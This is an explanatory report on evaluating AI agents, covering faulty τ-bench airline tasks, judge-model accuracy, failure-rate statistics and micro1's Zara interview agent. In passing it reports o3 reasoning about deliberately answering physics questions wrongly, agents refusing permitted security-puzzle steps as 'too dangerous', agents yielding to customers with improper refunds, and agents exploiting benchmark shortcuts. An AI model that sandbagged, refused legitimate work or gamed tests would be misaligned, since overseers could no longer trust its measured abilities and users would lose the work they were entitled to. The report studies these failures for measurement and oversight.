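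The scoring method can also create a link between an agent's actions and failure. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how far each τ-bench run departed from a correct one. With Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing database change cut the odds of success by 96%, and each extra or missing lookup by 19%. Actions that change the database make up only 14% to 18% of all steps, so they are a sensible place to start reading. But τ-bench grades the final database, so an agent that makes an extra change will nearly always fail, even if the change is harmless.

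### Half of the airline tasks were faulty

Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, using runs by 13 agents. They first looked for tasks where fewer than 5% of runs succeeded and more capable agents did relatively worse. A task with a wrong answer key can produce this pattern, because it penalises agents for following the policy.

Two judge models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read failed runs together with the policy and the answer key. The rubric asked whether the agent had followed the policy and reasonably done what the customer wanted. If so, it asked whether a fault in the benchmark best explained the failure. The researchers checked every task by hand and found faults in 25:

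- In nine tasks the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids.
- In eight the customer's instructions were ambiguous, or the model playing the customer departed from the intended conversation. One simulated customer confused the direction of a flight, and another cancelled a booking instead of asking for a compensation certificate.
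- In eight the database, a tool or the grader was wrong. One tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

Average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so the published figure was too low by nearly half. These averages imply that agents passed about 10.4 of the 50 tasks every time and that 10.0 of those were sound, so pass^5 on the faulty tasks was under 2%.

Faulty tasks have a smaller effect on the average success rate. Princeton University's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 13 agents with an average accuracy of 44%. On *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out 24 faulty tasks, the average is 62%. If both pages list the same agents, those agents passed about a quarter of their runs on the faulty tasks. An agent can occasionally pass such a task by making the same mistake that is in the answer key, but it seldom does so five times in a row.

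Dropping faulty tasks doesn't show how agents would do if the tasks were fixed. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon had fixed some in 2025, correcting the answer keys of 24 airline tasks. They also found that 31 of the 50 customer instructions lacked necessary detail. In one task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that correctly refused would fail.

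| Model | Original airline tasks | Repaired airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 rose 34 points, from the lowest score to the highest. Each score averages three runs of 50 tasks, so chance could explain gaps of a few points between models, but not a rise this large. Some of the rise may come from the clearer customer instructions, which could have made the tasks easier as well as fairer.

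Kirgis and colleagues learned of the Amazon review only after finishing their own. The two reviews agree that 20 tasks are faulty and 21 are sound, and they disagree about the other nine. If each had flagged the same number of tasks at random, they would have agreed on about 25 of the 50 instead of 41. Some corrections matter less than others. One only removes searches and arithmetic from the answer key, and that can't affect a grade based on the final database.

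The judge models did worse when measured against Kirgis and colleagues' manual check:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and colleagues | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. This makes it useful for shortlisting tasks for people to check, but not for counting faults. The measured precision also depends on whose labels count as correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged all 24 tasks that Amazon's reviewers had corrected, including four that the manual check had passed. If a task counts as faulty when either Amazon's reviewers or the manual check found a fault, Sonnet 4.5's precision rises from 73% to 85%.

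The rubric applied only to failed runs, so it couldn't find tasks that are too easy. *Veritas* (2026) reports 23 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, on which an agent that does nothing gets full marks. The correct solution to these tasks leaves the database unchanged, and the grader doesn't check the agent's messages for any required information. The benchmark underrates capable agents, and these tasks could also give an overcautious agent too high a score.

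Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, has since included fixes from Amazon and others in a new version, τ³-bench. Barres, the lead author of τ²-bench, dates the new version's release to March 18, 2026.

### Costly failures with the same score

Needlessly handing a customer over to staff and paying an improper refund count the same in the pass^5 score. Kirgis and colleagues therefore looked at 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer keeps pushing for an exception to the policy. They used a judge model to search for runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

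GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when customers argued. An airline would care a great deal about this difference, especially once customers discovered that arguing works. The ratio is uncertain because it comes from only 13 tasks and the researchers report no human check of the persuasion labels. Other logs contain equally expensive mistakes. The Princeton group found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card, and Kirgis and colleagues cite refunds and charges of more than double the correct amount.

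### Tools for reading logs

Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, runs evaluations and stores the logs in a standard format. Inspect Scout, a companion library, searches those logs and runs "scanners", simple programs or judge models that look for a pattern. Docent, made by the research organisation Transluce, uses a language model to apply a rubric to thousands of logs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has its own tool.

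The Princeton group used Docent and found that a scaffold in τ-bench's official code included real test tasks among its worked examples, so agents that used it had seen some of the answers. The group excluded that scaffold from its results, although it had already paid for the runs.

Dubois and colleagues show how an analysis with Inspect Scout develops. Their agents attempted 40 computer-security puzzles ten times each and did worse than expected. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring runs, they saw agents refusing steps as "too dangerous". A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed many that used other words.

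The researchers then wrote a rubric with four categories, ranging from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials the judge sometimes continued the puzzle instead of grading the run, so they clarified its instructions. On 400 samples, its labels matched a researcher's 99% of the time. But only one person labelled the samples, and the paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 without making clear which was the judge. After reviewing the results, the researchers also changed the definition of an indirect refusal and retested the judge on the same validation set, so the second test is weak evidence of how it would perform on new logs.

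### From flagged runs to a failure rate

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the airline's agent mishandled 200 of 10,000 refund runs in one month, or 2%. The judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Judge flags | Judge doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No failure | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

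Of the 670 flagged runs, 490 (73%) are false alarms. There are 49 good runs for every bad one, so a 5% error rate on the good runs produces more flags than the bad runs do. If the airline reported the flagged share as its failure rate, it would publish 6.7% instead of 2%.

In principle, the airline can correct for the judge's errors:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

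Here that gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, or 2%. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. With a specificity of 94%, the same 670 flags would imply a failure rate of 0.8%, and with 96%, they would imply 3.1%. To measure a specificity of about 95% to within one percentage point, the airline would need human labels for about 1,800 good runs.

It is safer to use the judge to decide which logs people read:

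1. The airline defines a failure and collects the month's complete logs, with the policy in force for each run.
2. Staff read a few dozen runs, write the rubric and test the judge on other runs.
3. The judge reads all 10,000 runs and flags 670.
4. Staff read all 670 and confirm 180 failures.
5. Staff read 500 randomly chosen runs that the judge didn't flag, and find one failure.

The estimated number of failures is 180 + 9,330 × 1/500, or about 199, which is 2.0% of all runs. One failure in 500 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from 1 to about 103 failures among the unflagged runs. The failure rate is therefore between about 1.8% and 2.8%, if the runs are independent and the staff's own labels are correct. (Staff can differ in how severely they grade.)

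If staff read 1,170 random runs without the judge, they would get an interval of about 1.2% to 2.9% and find about 23 failures to learn from, instead of 181.

The fifth step is easy to skimp on. The judge misses one failure in ten, but if staff checked only 100 flagged and 100 unflagged runs, they would probably find no failures among the unflagged ones and conclude that it misses none.

### Would better benchmarks be enough?

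Most of the faults in the airline case were mistakes in the benchmark, so the obvious remedy is to write better tasks, as developers are doing. A May 2026 update to Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, fixed 28 of its 89 tasks. In one task, the instructions had specified a different database language from the one the tests required. Reviewers of *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a set of 580 customer-service tasks, found 101 that needed correcting before release.

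Evaluators still need to read logs even when tasks are written carefully. Nine Terminal-Bench tasks developed problems because outside software changed after the benchmark was built. *SentinelBench* (2026), which tests agents on long monitoring jobs, describes repeatedly running agents on its own tasks and using coding agents to search the logs for failures that the tasks had caused. Kirgis and colleagues also argue that no designer can foresee every shortcut. On SWE-bench, for example, some agents found the future version of the code in the project's history.

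Still, reading logs isn't always the best way to find a fault. Running an agent that does nothing on τ²-bench took almost no effort and showed that it could pass some tasks, without anyone having to interpret its behaviour.

### Do only outcomes matter?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an agent succeeds matters, because a benchmark is meant to predict what will happen elsewhere, where a shortcut may not be available. For example, an agent that copies answers from a public dataset won't have such a dataset when it handles a customer's refund.

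The objection is stronger for mistakes that leave a visible result. An improper refund changes the database, so a grader could record the amount wrongly refunded without anyone reading the conversation. Logs matter more when the result looks right, as when the refund agent skips the identity check but happens to pay the right customer.

### Errors and costs of log analysis

Log analysis also relies on imperfect models and rubrics, which themselves need to be evaluated. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that performs poorly as an agent can still judge logs competently. They also expect an evaluator to learn more from reading a few logs closely than from spending the same money on extra runs, but they give no figures.

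The paper's results support a limited version of this claim. Two judges that wrongly flagged many sound tasks still helped people find faults that had distorted a widely used benchmark. If nobody had checked the judges' work, their count of faulty tasks would have been far too high. Extra runs would have measured pass^5 more precisely without revealing that half of the tasks were faulty.

### Written reasoning as evidence

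Kirgis and colleagues value the model's written reasoning because it can show what the agent intends to do before it acts. In a test they cite, OpenAI's model o3 wrote that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly" on physics questions to avoid an expected penalty for doing too well. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have concluded that o3 lacked the physics knowledge.

But a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its behaviour. Turpin, Michael and colleagues described such unfaithful explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which Dubois and colleagues cite. Reasoning can also record an intention that the model then drops. In another case that Kirgis and colleagues mention, o3 considered underperforming on a test but then answered honestly.

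Suspicious reasoning therefore justifies examining a run, but reasoning that looks fine doesn't prove that the agent acted correctly. To establish whether the refund agent checked a customer's identity, the airline should look for a tool call that performs the check.

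## 2025 to October 2026: scoring live sessions with reviewers and judge models

When a real customer writes to the refund agent, the airline has no reference answer to check against, so somebody has to decide afterwards whether the agent handled her request properly. In 2025 most organisations had people do this, often with help from a judge model. An October 2026 study of a job-interview agent shows how much the scores can depend on who gives them.

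### How teams judged their agents in 2025

The survey by Pan and colleagues drew 306 responses, but only 86 came from people with a system in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so some of the best-known figures have small bases:

| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Had no benchmark set | 75% | 20 teams interviewed |
| Relied on human checks | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Used a judge model | 52% | The same 31 answers |
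| Ran no more than about ten steps before a person stepped in | 68% | 60 survey answers |

With 31 answers, the 95% confidence intervals are 57% to 86% for human checks and 35% to 68% for judge models. 39% of respondents used both. Every interviewed team that used a judge model paired it with human review. In some of these teams, the judge model output a confidence rating for each response, and experts read the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest.

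Later surveys have more respondents, but companies with a commercial interest ran most of them. LangChain, which sells tools for monitoring and evaluating agents, reports 1,340 responses from late 2025 in its *State of Agent Engineering*. About 89% of respondents kept some record of what their agents did, but only 52% tested them on a fixed set of tasks and 37% evaluated them in live use. Among organisations that evaluated at all, 60% used human review and 53% used judge models, close to the figures from Pan and colleagues.

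Among teams with agents, the share that let them write data also rose from 52% to 89% in a year, according to *the 2026 ai engineering report* (Amplify Partners, 2026), an investment firm's survey of over 1,000 engineers. Most still required a person in the loop. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by the monitoring company Splunk, which asked 2,050 IT and engineering staff about agents that diagnose system failures. The survey found that 62% used such agents frequently, but 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output. In 38% of organisations, nobody had decided which team was responsible for a misbehaving agent.

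Agents that pass tests before release can still fail in use. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey of 140 self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members. Of those whose organisations tested before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or model feature pass and then fail in front of a customer within the past year. That figure counts organisations with at least one such failure, so the failure rate per release could be much lower. For example, a team that releases 20 changes a year, each with a 5% chance of such a failure, has a 64% chance of at least one. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that expected to keep human approval of changes to live systems rose from 20% in July to 42% in August, although the two surveys had different respondents.

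### Measures from live telemetry

An operator can compute several measures from its telemetry without grading any conversation. Suppose the airline's agent handles 20,000 runs in a week and makes 120,000 tool calls:

| Measure | Calculation | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | Runs marked complete / all runs | 17,600 / 20,000 = 88% | A wrong refund can be marked complete |
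| Escalation rate | Runs handed to staff / all runs | 1,800 / 20,000 = 9% | It also falls when the agent keeps cases it should hand over |
| Tool error rate | Failed tool calls / all tool calls | 2,400 / 120,000 = 2% | A call that returns an outdated policy isn't an error |
| Retry rate | Repeated tool calls / all tool calls | 1,800 / 120,000 = 1.5% | A retry can be a good recovery or part of a loop |
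| Reversal rate | Refunds later cancelled as wrong / refunds paid | 90 / 9,000 = 1% | Staff must notice the mistake, perhaps weeks later |
| Delay | Time from request to result | Median 20 seconds, slowest 5% over 6 minutes | It includes waiting for staff approval |
| Cost per completed task | Total cost / tasks completed | 66 cents | It depends on whose time the airline includes |

The 66 cents is based on assumed costs of 10 cents per run in model and tool fees, or $2,000 a week, and $6 of staff time per escalation, or $10,800 a week. The total is $12,800, and the agent and staff together complete 19,400 tasks, which works out to 66 cents per task. If the airline counted only the agent's fees and completed runs, the figure would be 11 cents.

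The difference can change which model to choose. A model at half the price would save $1,000 a week in fees, but if it raised the escalation rate from 9% to 10%, staff would handle 200 more cases at a cost of $1,200, and total costs would rise by $200 a week.

These measures are most useful when read together. If escalations fall while the reversal rate holds steady, the agent is probably handling more cases well. If reversals rise a few weeks later, the agent was probably keeping cases it should have escalated. The airline may not find the cause in its own code. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on telemetry from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, notes that changing the model, the prompt or the retrieved documents can shift delay, cost and failure rates without an obvious code change.

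### Service-level objectives and error budgets

An operator also has to decide how many failures are acceptable. Engineers who run large websites set a service-level objective, which Google's *Implementing SLOs* defines as a target level for a service's reliability. The error budget is whatever the target leaves over. Chronosphere's *SRE Fundamentals* gives it as 1 minus the objective. So if the airline's objective is that 99% of runs succeed, then

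error budget = (1 − 0.99) × 20,000 = 200 failed runs a week.

The airline can use the budget to decide when to act. If the agent has 120 failures in the first two days, it is on course for 420 by the end of the week, and the airline should stop releasing changes and look for the cause. If it has 40 by Friday, the airline has room to try a new prompt. In the Datadog talk *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, Google engineers credit the founder of Google's reliability team with the insight that 100% is the wrong target for nearly everything. A 100% target would leave a budget of zero, so nobody could ever release a change.

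This works well for a website because a failed page request usually produces an error code that a program can count. A refund for the wrong amount produces no error code, and although a judge model could look for such mistakes, most of its flags would be false alarms because these failures are so rare.

Staff could instead read a random 500 runs a week. If they found five failures, the estimated rate would be 1%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 2.3%, or from 65 to 460 failures that week. The airline couldn't tell whether it had met its objective. After 13 weeks, staff would have read 6,500 runs, and the interval around a 1% estimate would narrow to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes quarterly availability targets that engineers track weekly or daily. A quarter is also a more realistic period than a week for judging an agent's quality, while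 the telemetry counts can provide daily warnings.

Either two hundred clumsy apologies or two hundred refunds to strangers would use up this budget exactly. The airline therefore needs a separate, much stricter objective for serious failures, which raises the question of how to check it.

### No failures in 30,000 runs

Suppose the agent has completed 30,000 runs without once paying the wrong person. If the true rate of such mistakes is *f* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is

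(1 − f)^n ≈ e^(−nf).

This falls to 5% when nf is about 3. So at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (Xingyu Zhao's 119 conversations without a serious failure, which put the rate below 2.5%, follow the same rule.)

For 30,000 runs the limit is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. Despite the clean record, two payments a week could still be going to the wrong person. To rule out rates above 1 in 100,000, the airline would need 300,000 clean runs, which would take 15 weeks.

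The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. If the airline discovers only half of its misdirected payments, 30,000 apparently clean runs rule out only failure rates above 1 in 5,000. The runs must also all come from effectively the same agent, but the model, prompt or customer base may well change over fifteen weeks.

### Scoring 2,611 job interviews

Zara is an agent that interviews job applicants by video. It belongs to micro1, a company that recruits people for AI training and other remote work. *Zara* (2025) describes an earlier version that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. By 2026 a real-time voice model conducted the conversation while a text model handled reasoning and tool calls.

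The working paper *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, October 2026) uses 2,611 recordings of real interviews from late March to late August, collected in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight. Zara conducted an estimated 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week over that period, so reviewers watched fewer than four in every thousand.

Esposito, one of the paper's two authors, is also micro1's chief economist, according to the company's event announcement *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026). The paper assesses micro1's own agent and evaluation programme, using data from the company's records. It does include unflattering results, such as a rise in serious failures in the spring, and it doesn't claim that the programme improved the agent.

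Reviewers used a checklist with nine groups of items: conversation structure, interruptions, latency (the delay before Zara responds), speech pacing, coherence, synchronisation of sound and picture, freezes, audio quality and the outcome of the interview. The overall index is the share of items passed in each group, averaged over the nine groups. Zhang and Esposito report changes in the index in standard deviations of individual recordings' scores. Reviewers also rated their overall impression from 1 to 10 and flagged critical failures, such as dropped sessions or lost data.

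### A stricter reviewer hides an improvement

Reviewer A scored some of every batch and worked alone until May 21. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each later batch. (A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in one batch.) The model for each score is

score = true state of the agent + reviewer's severity + noise.

Averaged over a batch, the noise mostly cancels out but the severity doesn't:

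batch average = true state + Σ (share scored by reviewer *r* × severity of reviewer *r*) + average noise.

Within the same batches, B scored the index 0.79 standard deviations lower than A. If B scores half of a batch, the average falls by 0.5 × 0.79, or about 0.4, even if the agent hasn't changed. Zhang and Esposito estimate that Zara actually improved by 0.53 between the end of March and August 10. With an even split, the averages would look like this:

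| | End of March | August 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A's average | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Reviewer B's average | (not yet scoring) | −0.21 |
| Raw average | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The raw average rises by only 0.14, missing about three quarters of the gain. The pattern is nearly the same in the real data. Between May 9 and August 10, the raw average rose by 0.13 while the adjusted score rose by 0.48. Over the whole period, the fitted trend was 0.102 standard deviations a month after the adjustment but only 0.002 before it, so a manager looking at the raw chart would have seen almost no improvement from months of engineering work.

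The adjustment is possible because the two reviewers scored interviews from the same batches, so a difference between their averages within a batch can't come from a change in the agent over time. It could still arise if one reviewer was given harder interviews, so the assignment has to be unrelated to difficulty. Having both reviewers score some of the same recordings would remove this problem.

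The model also assumes that B is always stricter than A by the same amount. In the nine batches they shared, the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90, more than chance would explain. A scored every batch, so her scores alone can be used to check the trend. They rose by 0.124 a month, slightly more than the adjusted trend. If both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, neither method would detect it.

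#### One correction isn't enough

B was much stricter than A on latency, scoring it 1.40 standard deviations lower, but he scored conversation structure only 0.13 lower. The two reviewers agreed on events, such as whether the video froze, and disagreed on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. If B took over half of each batch from A, the latency score would fall by 0.70 standard deviations with no change in the agent. Engineers might then spend weeks speeding up responses that were already getting faster.

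B was more lenient than A on critical failures. He flagged 2.0% of his recordings and A flagged 5.0% of hers, partly because A also scored the earlier batches, when failures were more common. In the batches they both scored, the gap was 2.2 percentage points. B's arrival therefore made the index look worse and the critical failure rate look better. The raw critical failure rate fell by 1.16 percentage points a month. The adjusted rate fell by 0.78, and that decline could be due to chance.

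Zhang and Esposito point out that a new version of a judge model is in effect a new reviewer. If the airline switches judges in June, its chart of refund quality may jump that month. A change of judge model is easier to correct for than a change of human reviewer, because the airline can keep a few hundred old runs, have both versions score them, and measure the difference for each type of failure. It has to do this before the supplier withdraws the old version.

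### Critical failures peaked in May

The index and the critical failure rate showed different trends for Zara in the spring. After adjustment, the critical failure rate rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% around May 9, then fell to 2.5% by August 10. If the recordings were representative, then even by the lowest estimate of weekly volume, about 2,000 applicants a week had interviews with a serious fault at the peak.

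The rise followed an update on April 12, when engineers switched to a new voice model, rewrote part of the speech software and cut several hundred lines of the prompt. From the two batches before the update to the two after it, the index, which averages nine groups of items, rose by 0.20 and the score for conversation structure rose by 0.37. But the rate of critical failures, in which an applicant's interview broke down, also rose by 4.7 percentage points.

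Some of those breakdowns may have affected only the recording. Sound and picture were out of step in about 73% of critical failures, and engineers later found that when an applicant reconnected mid-interview, a second recording overwrote the first. A reviewer would have seen a broken interview even if the applicant had not experienced one. The records don't show when this fault began or how many recordings it affected.

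The last batch, from August 24, was incomplete and had no critical failures among 35 recordings. micro1 reported this as a rate of 0.0% in its summary. By the rule of three, 35 recordings without a critical failure are compatible with a true rate of over 8%, higher than the peak in May.

The checklist didn't cover some of the problems that annoyed the reviewer. From mid-May, on a test version that applicants never saw, the average impression score fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9 over the worst weeks, while the index barely changed. This is a good reason to keep a question about overall impression in a technical review, even though it is more subjective than the rest.

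### How long an evaluation stays useful

Suppose the airline scores its agent in March and then stops. By June it knows less about the agent, even if it hasn't released any changes. Zhang and Esposito model the true state as moving randomly from week to week:

state next week = state this week + effect of logged changes + unexplained movement.

If the unexplained movement has variance *q* per week, and the last evaluation left an uncertainty with variance *P*, the variance after *s* weeks is P + qs. An old evaluation stops being useful when this uncertainty is as large as a change the operator cares about. If that change has size *D*, the evaluation lasts for

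s = (D² − P) / q weeks.

For Zara, the unexplained movement had a standard deviation of 0.086 a week, so *q* is about 0.0074. Zhang and Esposito set *D* to 0.20, the rise in the index after the April update and the largest they saw around any update. Their forecasts imply that *P* was about 0.003. The result is (0.04 − 0.003)/0.0074, or about five weeks.

The five-week estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval of 1 to 21 weeks, because fourteen batches are too few to estimate a variance well. The model also assumes that the index wanders steadily, but it moved in a few steps. The largest step, a rise of 0.34, came between May 21 and June 1, seven weeks after the last update to the live system. Most of the evidence for the five-week estimate comes from this step, since leaving it out reduces the estimate of unexplained movement to zero.

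Nobody knows what caused the step. Engineers may have changed a setting that isn't in the code repository, or the supplier may have updated a model without changing its name. Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in 2025 and 2026 show that both kinds of change can affect quality without users being told. The share of applicants interviewing for software jobs also rose, from 17% in March to 27% in May. The step came just after B joined. The gap between A and B hardly changed, so A can't have become more lenient on her own, but the two reviewers may have settled on a more generous reading of the checklist.

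The airline should therefore estimate *q* from its own scores rather than adopt five weeks as a standard. It should also measure again after every release instead of waiting for the next scheduled date. An agent on a fixed model version with all its settings under version control would probably need fewer scheduled evaluations than Zara.

#### Choosing the interval

More frequent evaluation costs more but leaves the operator less often in the dark. When sampling error is small compared with the drift between evaluations, the cheapest interval is

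h = √(2c / (κq)) weeks,

where *c* is the cost of one evaluation and κ is what each unit of variance costs the operator per week through worse decisions. Faster drift or higher stakes shorten the interval, and costlier reviews lengthen it. Because of the square root, an operator whose agent drifts four times as fast should evaluate twice as often.

Zhang and Esposito don't calculate *h* for Zara because they know neither the full cost of an evaluation nor κ. But they do report that reviewers' pay came to $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 a fortnight. If $3,600 is used as a rough stand-in for *c* and *q* is 0.0074, the formula gives two weeks as the best interval when κ is about $243,000. At that κ, an uncertainty of 0.20 standard deviations (a variance of 0.04) would cost micro1 nearly $10,000 a week. If it cost a quarter of that, reviewing every four weeks would be better. A manager can't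 look up this cost, but may well be able to say whether $10,000 seems too high.

### Support tickets as a second source

Reviewers' scores are more convincing if evidence from outside the review process supports them. From May 4, micro1 kept daily counts of support tickets. Applicants filed an average of 46 a day about interviews, and users filed 312 about other technical issues. Zhang and Esposito compared the two counts, because a surge in traffic or a change in how staff sort tickets should affect both.

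Between May and mid-September, the number of interviews roughly doubled, while the number of interview tickets rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance. The ratio of interview tickets to interviews fell by about 7% a month, and the ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets fell by about 10% a month.

The reviewers also found a change in this direction, but the evidence here is weaker than the headline figure suggests. If the period ends on August 31 instead of September 17, the fall is 8% a month relative to technical tickets and 4% relative to interviews, and neither is statistically distinguishable from no change. The interview volumes are estimates. Technical tickets may also have risen for reasons unrelated to Zara, which would lower the ratio without any improvement in the interviews.

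Ticket counts also depend on how willing people are to complain, and an applicant who wants the job may keep quiet about a bad interview. The share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79% for April's job postings to 44% for August's. Zhang and Esposito think applicants without a contact at the company may complain more readily. If so, the real improvement would be larger than the tickets show. The counts can't confirm the rise in critical failures after April 12, because most of that rise happened before the counts began.

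### Did the evaluation cause the improvement?

micro1 started evaluating Zara in March, and Zara had improved by August. The study can't show that one led to the other, because micro1 evaluated the agent throughout and there is no similar agent without evaluation to compare it with. Engineers also replaced the voice model twice during those months, and they might have made the same improvements without any reviewers.

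Zhang and Esposito make the formal point that scores don't reduce failures if the repairs would be the same whatever the reviewers found. It is unclear from the records whether micro1's engineers acted on the findings. Reviewers delivered results about every two weeks, but the live system received only three updates that affected Zara's behaviour. None of the code changes mentions a reviewer's finding. Of 27 groups of changes, 63% came within a week after reviewers had finished half of a batch, compared with 67% expected for randomly chosen dates.

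The decline on the test version comes closest to showing that the reviews helped. Reviewers' impressions became much worse, engineers withdrew a change they had been trying, and the problem never reached applicants. But the engineers may have noticed the problem in their own tests, and the decline began three weeks before the first logged change that might explain it.

To do better, a company would have to plan for the question from the start. Engineers could record which finding, if any, led to each change, and the company could vary how thoroughly it evaluates the agent from one period to the next. Starting evaluation in some regions before others wouldn't work, because all regions share the same agent and would benefit from the same fixes.

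Zhang and Esposito have no estimate of the programme's effect, so they calculate how large it would have to be to cover the reviewers' pay. In September, micro1 received 428 fewer interview tickets than it would have if the ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets had stayed at its May level. If each ticket costs $100 to handle, the programme would have to have caused 18% of that reduction. At $25 a ticket, the share rises to 73%. Both figures leave out engineers' time. The average reduction from June to September was also much smaller than September's, so the programme would have to have caused a larger share of it.

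## Late 2026: what is published and what it tells a user

micro1 could assess Zara because it had the recordings. A company that is only thinking of buying an agent has to rely on what the seller and outside testers publish. Much of that material consists of test scores, and a buyer often can't work out from them how often the agent would fail on its own customers' requests.

### What developers disclose

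In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. They looked for 45 fields of information on each agent and found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were worst in safety and evaluation, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Nine developers reported scores on capability benchmarks.

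The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* identifies 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Results for the underlying model are more common, but they don't cover the tools, permissions and instructions that the scaffold adds.

An empty field means that the researchers found no public information, though the developer may still have done testing. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies responded with substantive comments. Even a full entry wouldn't show how reliable an agent is, because a developer could fill in all eight safety fields without measuring how often its agent gets an ordinary task wrong. The safety documents from the large AI companies mostly cover misuse, loss of control and other severe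 risks.

The index also leaves out agents built for a single purpose, so the airline's refund agent wouldn't qualify. It does include the platforms on which an airline might build one, and these had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty. Staufer and colleagues explain that such an agent is a joint product of the platform's maker, who can't foresee every use, and the business that sets it up, which can't inspect the model. Buyers may not be able to fill the gaps with their own records either, because 12 of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

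Developers have disclosed more since then. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives the model a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task.

OpenAI also compared how often models caused unintended harm on computer tasks chosen to provoke it, and Astra caused it least often. To make the comparison fair, the company ran every model on the same generic scaffold, without the automatic review and confirmation rules that its customers normally get. OpenAI reports that Astra does even better with those protections, so the published comparison probably makes the product look worse than it is.

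### Live figures and their denominators

Some published figures come from real use, and the simplest is volume. *Introducing AutomationBench*, from the automation company Zapier, reports that the company handles over 2 billion AI tasks a month. This shows how much people use the service, but not how often tasks fail. At 2 billion tasks a month, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 2 million failed tasks, and a rate of 5% would mean 100 million.

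When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that requests fell back to an older model, Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, saw this fallback on 2% of the tasks in its benchmark of office work. The two figures may describe the same behaviour, since a session can include several tasks. If each task independently has a 2% chance of triggering the fallback, a session with two tasks has about a 4% chance of at least one fallback, and a session with three has about a 6% chance. Neither figure is a failure rate, because the older model may do the job well.

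The usual headline figure for a customer-service agent is its resolution rate, roughly the share of conversations it settles without staff. Companies can define this in several ways. Suppose 1,000 customers open a chat with the refund agent. Of these, 150 leave before the agent has tried anything, the agent hands 250 to staff, and the other 600 chats end without a handover. Of those 600 customers, 400 confirm that the problem is solved and 200 stop replying. Within a week, 60 of the 600 return with the same problem.

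| What counts as resolved | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No handover, among chats where the agent tried something | 600 / 850 | 71% |
| No handover, among all chats | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| No handover and no return within a week | 540 / 1,000 | 54% |
| The customer confirmed it | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |

A seller could advertise 71% and a stricter competitor 40% for identical performance. None of the four definitions checks whether the refund was correct.

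Service-status pages have a similar limitation. Uptime of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month, but a server that promptly returns bad answers counts as up. The server faults that affected Claude in August 2025 mostly caused bad answers rather than outages, so uptime would have been a poor guide to them.

### The Princeton tracker and the leaked answers

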